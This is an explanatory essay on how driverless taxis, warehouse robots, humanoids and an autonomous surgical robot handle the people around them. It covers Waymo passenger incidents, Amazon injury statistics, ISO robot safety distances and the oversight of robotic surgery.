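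On 9 May two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson, smashed its windows and climbed on it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* records that one of them had grabbed the bumper and that remote support declined Watson's request to move the car. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. According to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, the attack lasted about ten minutes and Watson could not sound the horn.

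A company may fail to give passengers what they want because safety rightly comes first, because the interest is hard to measure, or because serving it costs money. Safety is a good reason not to drive into the men in front of the car, but a weaker one for refusing every request to move, since reversing slowly might be safe if the road behind is clear. Measuring a threat is hard for software but much easier for an employee who can see the camera pictures and hear the passenger. Six minutes is plenty of time for that employee to decide, so speed is no reason to leave the decision to software. Such attacks seem rare enough that staff time would cost little, but liability may matter more. The company will have to answer for any injury the car causes to an attacker, whereas the attacker is the obvious person to blame if the passenger is hurt.

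Waymo called Fulop's experience very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence", and said its support team had stayed on the phone throughout. The company gave 15 million rides in 2025, so even 100 attacks that year would have been one in every 150,000 rides. Waymo tells passengers who feel threatened to call the emergency services, and warns that the car may stay where it is until the police arrive.

Staying put can work out well. In May 2025 five men on electric bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and demanded that its passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. They gave up after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe inside and thought a human driver might have panicked or made the situation worse.

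Safety is a much poorer explanation for why Amina Green's Waymo stayed stalled in 2024. Two men had blocked the car and demanded her phone number, but it was still stalled after they left, according to The Autopian's *Creeps Block a Waymo Driverless Taxi to Harass Woman Inside*. It moved off once she contacted support.

### Stopping a car that has gone wrong

Passengers in a Waymo can adjust the seats, windows, temperature and music. They can change the destination, call support or press "Pull over", which makes the car look for a safe place to stop. Waymo's *In-car features* says that "all other controls are off-limits".

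These controls have not always been enough. Fortune (2025) reported that Mike Johns was on his way to catch a flight when his Waymo began circling a car park. A support agent spoke to him through the speakers but could do little to stop the car. In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade along Highway 101 drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up, with police following, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, describes passengers getting out in the street after their car took a wrong route that they could not override.

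A car can circle for a long time without its planner detecting a problem. The planner scores only the next few seconds, and it typically measures progress along a route set by other software. If that route is a loop, every lap counts as progress. The passenger knows at once that something is wrong, but the car cannot use that knowledge unless the passenger has a way to enter it.

Waymo has a sound safety reason for not letting passengers take the wheel. They may be drunk or blind, and even a sober passenger who can drive would take over badly after looking at a phone. But a passenger could stop the car with a button instead. At walking pace in an empty car park, the button could apply the brakes immediately. On a freeway, doing so could cause a fatal crash, so the car would have to find a safe place to stop first. Software can easily make the response depend on the speed and the road.

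Passengers can also be mistaken about what they can do. A group who said a Waymo had locked them in recorded an employee telling them that support could not "physically move the cars". Waymo told The Daily Dot that the passengers could have left at any time, because pulling the door handle twice unlocks and opens the door. The feature is of limited use to a frightened passenger who doesn't know about it.

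### The last hundred metres

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a study of simulated driving, a car gets its reward for arriving when it comes within 2 metres of a goal. The goal is a point on the road, and somebody else has to decide how far that point is from the passenger's door. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, a car may drop a passenger in a shop's car park rather than at the entrance.

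For most people, a fixed pick-up or drop-off point is a small nuisance. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 users of driverless taxis in China and took 22 rides themselves. Fixed pick-up and drop-off points were among the main complaints, even though all the interviewees were between 19 and 29. Crossing a car park to reach the car is much harder for someone who can't see. Blind and low-vision participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) said they were especially vulnerable when finding, boarding and leaving the car without a sighted companion. Some also worried about finding their way after the car had gone.

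A human taxi driver can stop briefly in a traffic lane and walk the passenger to the door. A driverless car has a safety reason not to block the lane, and it has no driver to accompany the passenger. Waymo offers spoken directions to the destination, a melody that helps passengers find the car, and a setting called "Minimize walking time", which brings the car to the passenger's side of the street. But Waymo's *Accessibility features* warns that even with this setting some passengers may have to walk for a few minutes. Distance to a door is fairly easy to measure, but the same distance is harder for some passengers than for others, so a planner would need information about each passenger to decide how much weight to give it.

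Wheelchair access has more to do with cost. Waymo offers wheelchair-accessible vehicles in some cities, but they have human drivers, who help passengers board and secure their chairs. In August 2026 Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, asked Nevada's authorities to halt Waymo's service around Las Vegas, days after they had allowed it to deploy 1,000 cars. State law requires companies to provide an accessible vehicle on request, but Waymo had no supplier under contract, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026). Waymo said it would comply with the law. Brickl argues that substitute rides can cost more and take longer to arrive.

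The obstacle is partly technical. No existing car both meets Waymo's specifications and takes a wheelchair, and the batteries under an electric car's floor get in the way of a ramp. But Amazon designed a car specifically for its Zoox taxi service, and it cannot take a wheelchair either. A company designing a car from scratch can make room for a ramp if it is willing to pay for one, so the lack of wheelchair access is hard to blame on safety or measurement.

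### Who sees the footage

A driverless car needs its outside cameras to drive. Its cabin cameras aren't needed for driving, but they can show some of what a driver would have noticed, such as a collapsed passenger, a forgotten bag or a slashed seat. Waymo says in its privacy policy, updated in August 2026, that it records video inside the car during trips, but records sound only when a passenger is talking to support or chooses to switch on the microphones. Under the policy, it may disclose personal information to the police in response to legal requests, and also to protect its own property or other people's safety.

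In July 2026 Waymo's monitoring led police to detain two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California. Police said that the teenagers had been drinking and firing toy guns from the car, and that Waymo had disabled the car and called the police. Officers responding to a report of a real gun made a high-risk stop, then released the teenagers to their parents. NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who compares such monitoring to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror. The comparison is fair for watching passengers, but the car's monitoring also keeps a recording. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, doubts that passengers are fully informed about how companies will use the data, and says existing technology would protect them better.

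Driverless cars film people on the pavement who have not agreed to it. Video from a Waymo helped police investigate a hit-and-run in Los Angeles in 2025, but critics suggested that the authorities were using the fleet as a mobile surveillance platform. NPR also reports that Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Those figures cover all of Google's platforms, so they are weak evidence of how often police request video from driverless taxis.

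Police do not always get the video they want from a driverless car. CyberGuy's *Thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* describes a theft in which detectives obtained a warrant months later, after the cabin video was gone. Waymo had blurred the faces in the street video to protect bystanders.

Passengers can have even more trouble getting the footage. Watson asked Waymo for the recording of the attack, and Waymo refused, saying the request had no proper legal justification. Barmann adds that the police could not seek a warrant unless Waymo wanted to press charges over the damaged car. Safety doesn't explain this refusal, but handling requests takes staff time, and footage could help a passenger sue. In Britain, where data protection law gives people a right to see recordings of themselves, Waymo has a form for requesting a blurred clip of about 30 seconds from its external cameras. Waymo also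 tells Californians that they can request a copy of their personal information, which it defines to include video recorded inside the car, subject to some exceptions. Barmann does not say whether Watson relied on that right.

### Cars that push a little harder

Waymo adjusts how its cars drive when caution becomes a problem for the business. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that people in San Francisco had noticed its cars starting to roll before a pedestrian had quite cleared the crossing. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been making the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

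Passengers gain from this too. Jennifer Jeffries, who once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, used to avoid Waymos downtown. She now finds they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, according to an extract in Human Progress' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Quicker trips also bring in more fares. If the average job fell from 20 minutes to 19, a car working 16 hours a day could do 50 jobs instead of 48.

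In the simplified formula, assertive driving means raising the weight on delay or lowering one of the others. The invented weights from the blocked car show what that does. Starting two seconds early saves 0.033 points of delay. Leaving aside the penalty for breaking a rule, the planner will start early as long as doing so adds less than this chance of injuring the pedestrian:

0.033 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1 in 30,000

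Doubling the weight on delay makes the planner accept a risk of 1 in 15,000. Waymo's weights are not public, but its low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that it accepts far smaller risks than these. Still, a pedestrian who is startled when a car starts moving gets no benefit from the faster trip, and injury figures don't include such scares.

Companies can therefore respond to interests other than safety when they can measure them and they affect revenue. Delay meets both conditions. A passenger's fear during an attack is harder to measure and, because attacks are rare, probably has little effect on sales.

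### Riders who prefer having no driver

Some passengers regard the driver as the main danger or nuisance. Green concluded that a Waymo still felt safer than a ride-hailing car, where drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. Waymo's head of consumer research told WTOP's *Could driverless car service make women feel safer calling a ride* (2026) that the company's surveys show women feel safer using the service. Waymo has an obvious interest in that finding and now uses it in advertising. Chemello was uneasy about this in *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis* (2026).

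The same passenger can also want a driver at one moment and not at another, because a driver is a possible attacker but is the person most able to help if someone else attacks. In Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024), a San Francisco woman named Stephanie says she chose Waymo to avoid being alone with a strange man, then wished for a driver when a car full of shouting men followed her and her sister home.

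Blind passengers with guide dogs have a more specific reason to want driverless cars. Human drivers often refuse to take the dogs, although the law forbids it. Stanley (2025), in *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence*, calls such refusals "a weekly, if not daily, indignity". Stanley works for the American Council of the Blind, one of several disability organisations that advise Waymo, and Waymo has given money to some of them. But guide-dog users complained about refusals independently of Waymo's funding, and a driverless car has no driver who might dislike dogs and refuse them.

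Other blind passengers value being alone. The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026) describes Ruben Brunt, who has a rare eye disorder and sometimes travels for an hour to San Francisco just to ride in a Waymo and play music as if the car were his own. Deng and He found that sighted users also treated the car as a semi-private space, even though they knew it had cameras. The quality of the service varies by company. In Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi*, a blind passenger who had tried three companies called Waymo "by far the best" for accessibility.

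All these people had chosen to ride. In a Pew Research Center poll published in July 2026, only 5% of Americans had ever been in a driverless car, and 71% said they would feel uncomfortable in one. Price also limits the choice, as Waymo's rides cost about 30% more on average than other ride-hailing services. Sarah Funes, who is partially blind and has a service dog, said she would use only Waymo if it didn't cost her almost three times as much.

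## Robots in warehouses, homes and operating rooms

Driverless taxis have to move among people who have had no training or warning. Most industrial robots, such as the arms that weld car bodies, avoid this problem by working behind a fence. Where people and robots share a space in a factory, a sensor can take the supervisor's place and stop the robot when someone comes too close.

### How close is too close

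The robot has to start stopping while the person is still far enough away. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, a 2021 survey of robot sensors, explains the calculation in the international specification ISO/TS 15066. In simplified form:

separation distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margins

The margins allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. If the sensors cannot measure the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, or 2 metres per second when the person is within half a metre, as Bricher and Müller (2025) explain in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*.

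Take a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second towards someone walking at 1.6. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres:

1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 ≈ 1.1 m

Now suppose that a supervisor has to notice the person and press a stop button, which takes 1 second:

1.6 × 1.3 + 1 × 1 + 0.15 + 0.2 ≈ 3.4 m

The same argument about reaction time favours automatic braking in cars, but here a slower reaction requires more floor space. A circle with a radius of 3.4 metres covers almost ten times the area of one with a radius of 1.1 metres, so a factory that relied on the supervisor would have to keep people out of far more of the building.

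The result holds only if people approach no faster than the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the arm needs to stop, and would reach it while it was still moving.

The sensing often matters more than the robot. The 2021 survey calculates a separation distance of only 0.24 metres for the UR10e, a common factory arm whose controller reacts in 4 thousandths of a second, but this leaves out the margins for detecting the person, which depend on the sensor. Bricher and Müller used a camera and neural networks to locate separate parts of the body, since a robot can safely touch some parts harder than others. Their robot slowed down instead of stopping when someone came near, and finished a screw-driving task up to 15% faster than with conventional safety equipment. They present this as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

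Slowing a robot down is enough only if a collision at the lower speed would not injure anyone. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, including limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. The standard sets separate limits for a blow from which the person can recoil and for a body part trapped against something, such as a hand pinned to a table. Whoever installs the robot has to measure these forces.

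The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the whole job. For example, an arm that can bump into someone without hurting them becomes unsafe when it holds a knife.

A factory can meet all these requirements and still injure its workers. The separation distance is meant to prevent collisions, but a worker who never comes within 1.1 metres of a robot may still have to bend and twist thousands of times a day to keep up with it.

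### Faster work beside the robots

Amazon now has more than one million robots, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). In many of its warehouses, robots bring tall shelving units to a worker at a station, who picks out the items customers have ordered. Not having to walk between shelves saves the worker effort but also removes the pause between items. Carrier Management (2020) reported on an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which found that workers in traditional warehouses had to handle about 100 items an hour, while those in robotic ones had to handle as many as 400, or one every nine seconds.

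Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared robotic and non-robotic warehouses in a study of more than 140 Amazon sites between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, that made someone miss work. But they had 77% more injuries such as sprains and strains, which often put people on lighter duties instead of keeping them off work. This increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). In online posts, people who worked beside robots described the job as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported having to pick items two or three times as fast.

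Whether the total number of injuries rises depends on the mix. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 3 severe and 3 less severe injuries a year for every 100 workers. With the study's percentages, a robotic one would have:

3 × 0.6 + 3 × 1.77 ≈ 7.1

That is more than the original 6, although fewer people are badly hurt. A worker might reasonably accept a few more strains to avoid a broken leg, but a strain that becomes chronic can also end a career.

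An earlier analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, was much less favorable to the robots. It found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other warehouses, as OnLabor reports. The results differ partly because the coalition counts an injury as serious if it puts someone on lighter duties. But the later study's percentages would produce a 54% increase only if the less severe injuries outnumbered the severe ones by about four to one. The rest of the gap may come from other differences between the buildings, such as their size and what they stock.

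Robots do not always speed up work for the people beside them. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites Italian research in which adopting industrial robots reduced fatal and non-fatal accidents, especially among men in physically demanding jobs. In South Korea, workers more exposed to robots made fewer injury claims, with the largest fall in cases of permanent disability. A welding robot replaces the welder, whereas the robots that carry Amazon's shelves leave the last step to a person and bring work as fast as that person can handle it.

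### The Senate report and Amazon's reply

In December 2024 the Democratic staff of the US Senate's committee on health and labour (HELP), then led by Bernie Sanders, published the results of an 18-month investigation. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* concludes that the injury rate in Amazon's warehouses was nearly twice that in other companies' warehouses in each of the previous seven years. The table gives the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 100 workers.

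| Year | Amazon's warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Amazon called the report "wrong on the facts". It said its injury rate had fallen 28% since 2019 and its rate of injuries causing missed work had fallen 75%, while its deliveries had become faster. It prefers to compare itself with large warehouses because the buildings in its comparison average 1,400 employees.

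Both of Amazon's comparisons make it look better than it should. The company employs nearly 80% of the people who work in large American warehouses, so the right-hand column is mostly Amazon's own data. The other comparison starts from 2019, which was an unusually bad year. Measured from 2020, the improvement is less than 1%.

Faster deliveries are also weak evidence of how fast people work. Amazon says it sped up deliveries by storing products closer to customers, which could well be true. But workers could still have to pick an item every ten seconds, even if parcels travel a shorter distance.

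The committee's case has weaknesses too. Its staff interviewed 135 of more than 800,000 workers, and injured workers are more likely to come forward. Their accounts show what can happen in Amazon's warehouses but not how often it happens. The company's own research is better evidence, because the people who did it had no reason to make Amazon look bad.

One internal project, called Elderwand, calculated how many items a picker in a robotic warehouse could handle before the risk to the lower back became too high. The answer was at most 1,940 in a ten-hour shift. Several pickers told the committee that Amazon expected 350 an hour. Allowing an hour for breaks, that comes to:

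350 × 9 = 3,150

This is 62% above the limit. The average picker across the network was also over it in August 2021, though by less.

Elderwand's team proposed software that would stop giving work to anyone going too fast until that person had rested. Amazon tried it briefly and says it was ineffective. An Amazon witness testified that it failed because it could not enforce the limit on pace. That is a good reason to reject the software but not the limit itself, which Amazon could have enforced by asking workers for fewer items.

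Another project, Soteria, examined two policies from the pandemic, when Amazon stopped disciplining people for working too slowly and gave them more time off. The team found that both policies reduced the risk of injury and asked Amazon to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing productivity and on-time delivery. Amazon says its economists later found Soteria's methods flawed. The drop in injuries in 2020 fits Soteria's finding but is weak evidence for it, because the pandemic changed so much else in the warehouses.

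After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington state threw out citations against Amazon, ruling that the state had not established that the company's pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, then agreed to withdraw all but one of its ergonomic citations. The Washington ruling does not establish that the work is safe.

Amazon says its targets are reasonable because it bases them on what each site's team already achieves. But a pace that most people can keep up this week may still damage their backs over five years. And if people hurry because they fear discipline, next week's target will be based on that faster pace. As with a taxi's objective function, the company measures what it wants more of, and items per hour are much easier to count than back strain.

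Later figures have not settled the argument. Amazon aimed to halve its injury rate by 2025, but the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) calculates that the 2024 rate was still more than 80% above that target. Amazon's *2025 Year in Review* reports a 43% improvement worldwide over six years. The Center is a coalition of unions that want to organise Amazon's workers, and Amazon wants to protect its reputation, so each has chosen the starting point that suits it.

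These warehouses still use sensors and fences to oversee the robots' movements, but oversight of the human's work has weakened. The committee found that Amazon uses automated systems to start disciplinary proceedings against people who fall behind. A supervisor on the floor could see that someone was limping, or that the shelves were full of heavy pet food that day, and decide not to discipline them. A system that counts items can account for this only if someone has given it the information.

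### Humanoids in factories

Several companies are now building *humanoids*, robots with two arms and usually two legs, which they hope will do any job in a building designed for people. These robots often do less without help than the videos suggest. In April 2025 Fortune published Del Rey's *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI...*, which questioned claims by Figure, a Californian company, about its robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina.

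That November, Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts there in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. The robots did one task in one place, moving sheet metal from a rack to a welding fixture, and the total doesn't show how often someone had to free a jammed part. Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has had a similarly narrow job carrying plastic bins in a Georgia warehouse, in an area closed to people. These factories and warehouses have so far treated humanoids much like robot arms, by keeping people away from them.

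### When switching off is dangerous

Keeping people away from a robot doesn't work in a kitchen, and neither does the usual emergency stop if the robot walks on two legs. When a robot arm loses power, brakes lock its joints and hold it in place. A two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

A rough calculation shows the danger. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid column, its head would hit the floor at:

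√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which would slow the fall. But the robot could still land on someone 1.7 metres away, well beyond the 1.1 metres that protected a person from the arm. Designers can have the robot sit or kneel before it switches off, but this takes time and relies on the same motors and software that may have failed.

Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 excludes consumer products for the home, robots that serve the public, and robots mounted on mobile platforms. An older standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, but it dates from 2014, before anyone was selling humanoids to households. In 2025 ISO's experts were drafting a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. It would help factories first, even though robots in homes have to move around stairs, toddlers and dogs.

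The best-known dispute over humanoid safety also involves Figure. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says he warned that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). According to Newsio (2025), he gave the warning to the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, and Figure dismissed him in September, days after his most direct complaints. In the suit, he also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

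Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, quotes a post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach". The post does little to undermine Gruendel's case, because it was mainly about the battery, and a safety chief who has doubts about a product seldom publishes them while still employed.

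The lawsuit is about whether Figure punished an employee for raising concerns, so a court could decide it without ruling on how dangerous the robots are. The danger is easier to determine, because a laboratory can measure how hard a robot's arm hits a dummy and compare the result with the limits for each part of the body. A company that wants to sell robots to families could publish the results of such tests even if the law doesn't require it.

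### The person behind the robot's eyes

Some home robots have a human in the loop who works remotely. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid priced at about $20,000, with deliveries planned from 2026. 1X said NEO could do simple things by itself, such as opening a door or fetching an object. For a job it had not learned, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset would see through the robot's cameras and control it. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO that autumn, a person controlled everything it did.

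The remote operator moves the robot's limbs directly, which a Waymo remote assistant does not do with a car's controls. Recordings of people folding laundry through the robot's arms can also train the software to fold laundry later. But remote control protects poorly against sudden accidents, because the operator would react too late, as with a remotely driven car.

Buyers may also not realise how much of a robot's work a person is doing. At a Tesla event in October 2024, remote operators helped humanoid robots serve drinks and chat with guests, which made the robots look more capable than they were. Investors who are misled in this way can lose money, and a family that thinks software alone is controlling its robot may undress in front of a remote operator.

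1X says that its operators can connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners can blur people in the picture and mark rooms as off-limits. These measures are sensible, but a visitor or a child has not approved anything, and recordings can be shared more widely than anyone intended. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that contractors who labelled pictures from test versions of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners had shared some of them online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people in those homes had agreed to send it video, though they presumably did not expect images from it to appear on social media.

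The reasons to leave the operator out of household robots are cost and privacy. Chores such as cleaning a kitchen are rarely urgent, so an operator would have time to direct them. But if a robot needs an employee for every hour of housework, the owner has to pay for that person's labor as well as the machine. Many owners would also rather have a machine in the bedroom than a stranger, just as some passengers of driverless taxis prefer to ride without a driver.

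### Eight gallbladders

Robots take part in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, but a surgeon controls every movement, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). In July 2025 a team led by Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University published an experiment in which software controlled the movements instead.

Kim, Chen and Hansen's *SRT-H* describes software with two parts. A planner chooses the next step and puts it into words, such as an instruction to grab a duct or move an arm slightly to the left. A second program turns the instruction into instrument movements, which it learned from videos of surgeons operating on dead pigs, with captions describing each task, according to The Robot Report. The test covered 17 tasks from the removal of a gallbladder, in which the robot had to identify the correct duct and artery, clip them and cut them.

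The robot completed the tasks on all eight organs it tried. People still did routine jobs such as changing its instruments, but nobody guided its movements. According to Electronics360, it took longer than a surgeon would, but the results were comparable.

Success on every organ doesn't mean the robot made no errors. The planner can also issue corrections, for instance when the gripper misses its target, and recovering in this way is much of what the experiment was meant to demonstrate. It is an important ability because small errors add up over a long procedure. A robot that completed each task 99% of the time and could not recover would finish all 17 only 84% of the time:

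0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84

Eight organs are too few to establish how reliable the robot is. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. By the rule of three, the robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is no higher than theirs.

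The organs were also easier to operate on than a patient. According to GDN Online, the researchers had removed them from the animals before the test, so they did not bleed or move with breathing or a heartbeat. Patients who need the operation often have an inflamed gallbladder stuck to its surroundings, which makes the duct hard to identify, and a wrong cut can cover the camera in blood within seconds. Krieger compared the system to a driverless car that can "navigate any road, in any condition", but the experiment was an early success under controlled conditions.

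In 2022 the team's earlier robot, STAR, performed keyhole surgery on a live pig, New Atlas notes, but it followed a fixed plan on tissue that people had marked for it. The newer robot has coped with differences between organs, which STAR has not been shown to do, but it has not yet done so in a living body.

American rules for surgical robots still depend on a surgeon being in control. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the robots as devices that a surgeon controls directly, and does not regulate how surgeons practise. States license surgeons, and hospitals decide who may use which machine. A robot that decided where to cut would not fit this division, because a device would be making the judgement for which surgeons are licensed. Before selling one, a company would almost certainly have to run trials on patients, with permission from the FDA and approval from an ethics board.

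Regulators have already accepted some autonomy in operations on bone. TSolution One, which the FDA cleared for knee replacements in 2019, cuts the bone by itself according to a plan the surgeon has approved, while the surgeon watches and can stop it. This is much easier with bone than with a gallbladder, which changes shape whenever something touches it. Bone keeps its shape and an assistant can clamp it in place, so a plan made from a scan the week before is still accurate.

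Removing a gallbladder is also slow enough for a person to check the important decisions. Most of the 17 tasks are harmless to repeat, but nobody can undo a cut through the wrong duct. A hospital could let the robot position its instruments on its own and require a surgeon to approve each clip and each cut. The planner already outputs its next step in words, so the surgeon would know what the robot was about to do, and taking half a minute to look at the duct would do the patient very little harm. The surgeon would also have to be able to finish the operation by hand if the robot failed, and would need to keep doing some operations without it to stay in practice.
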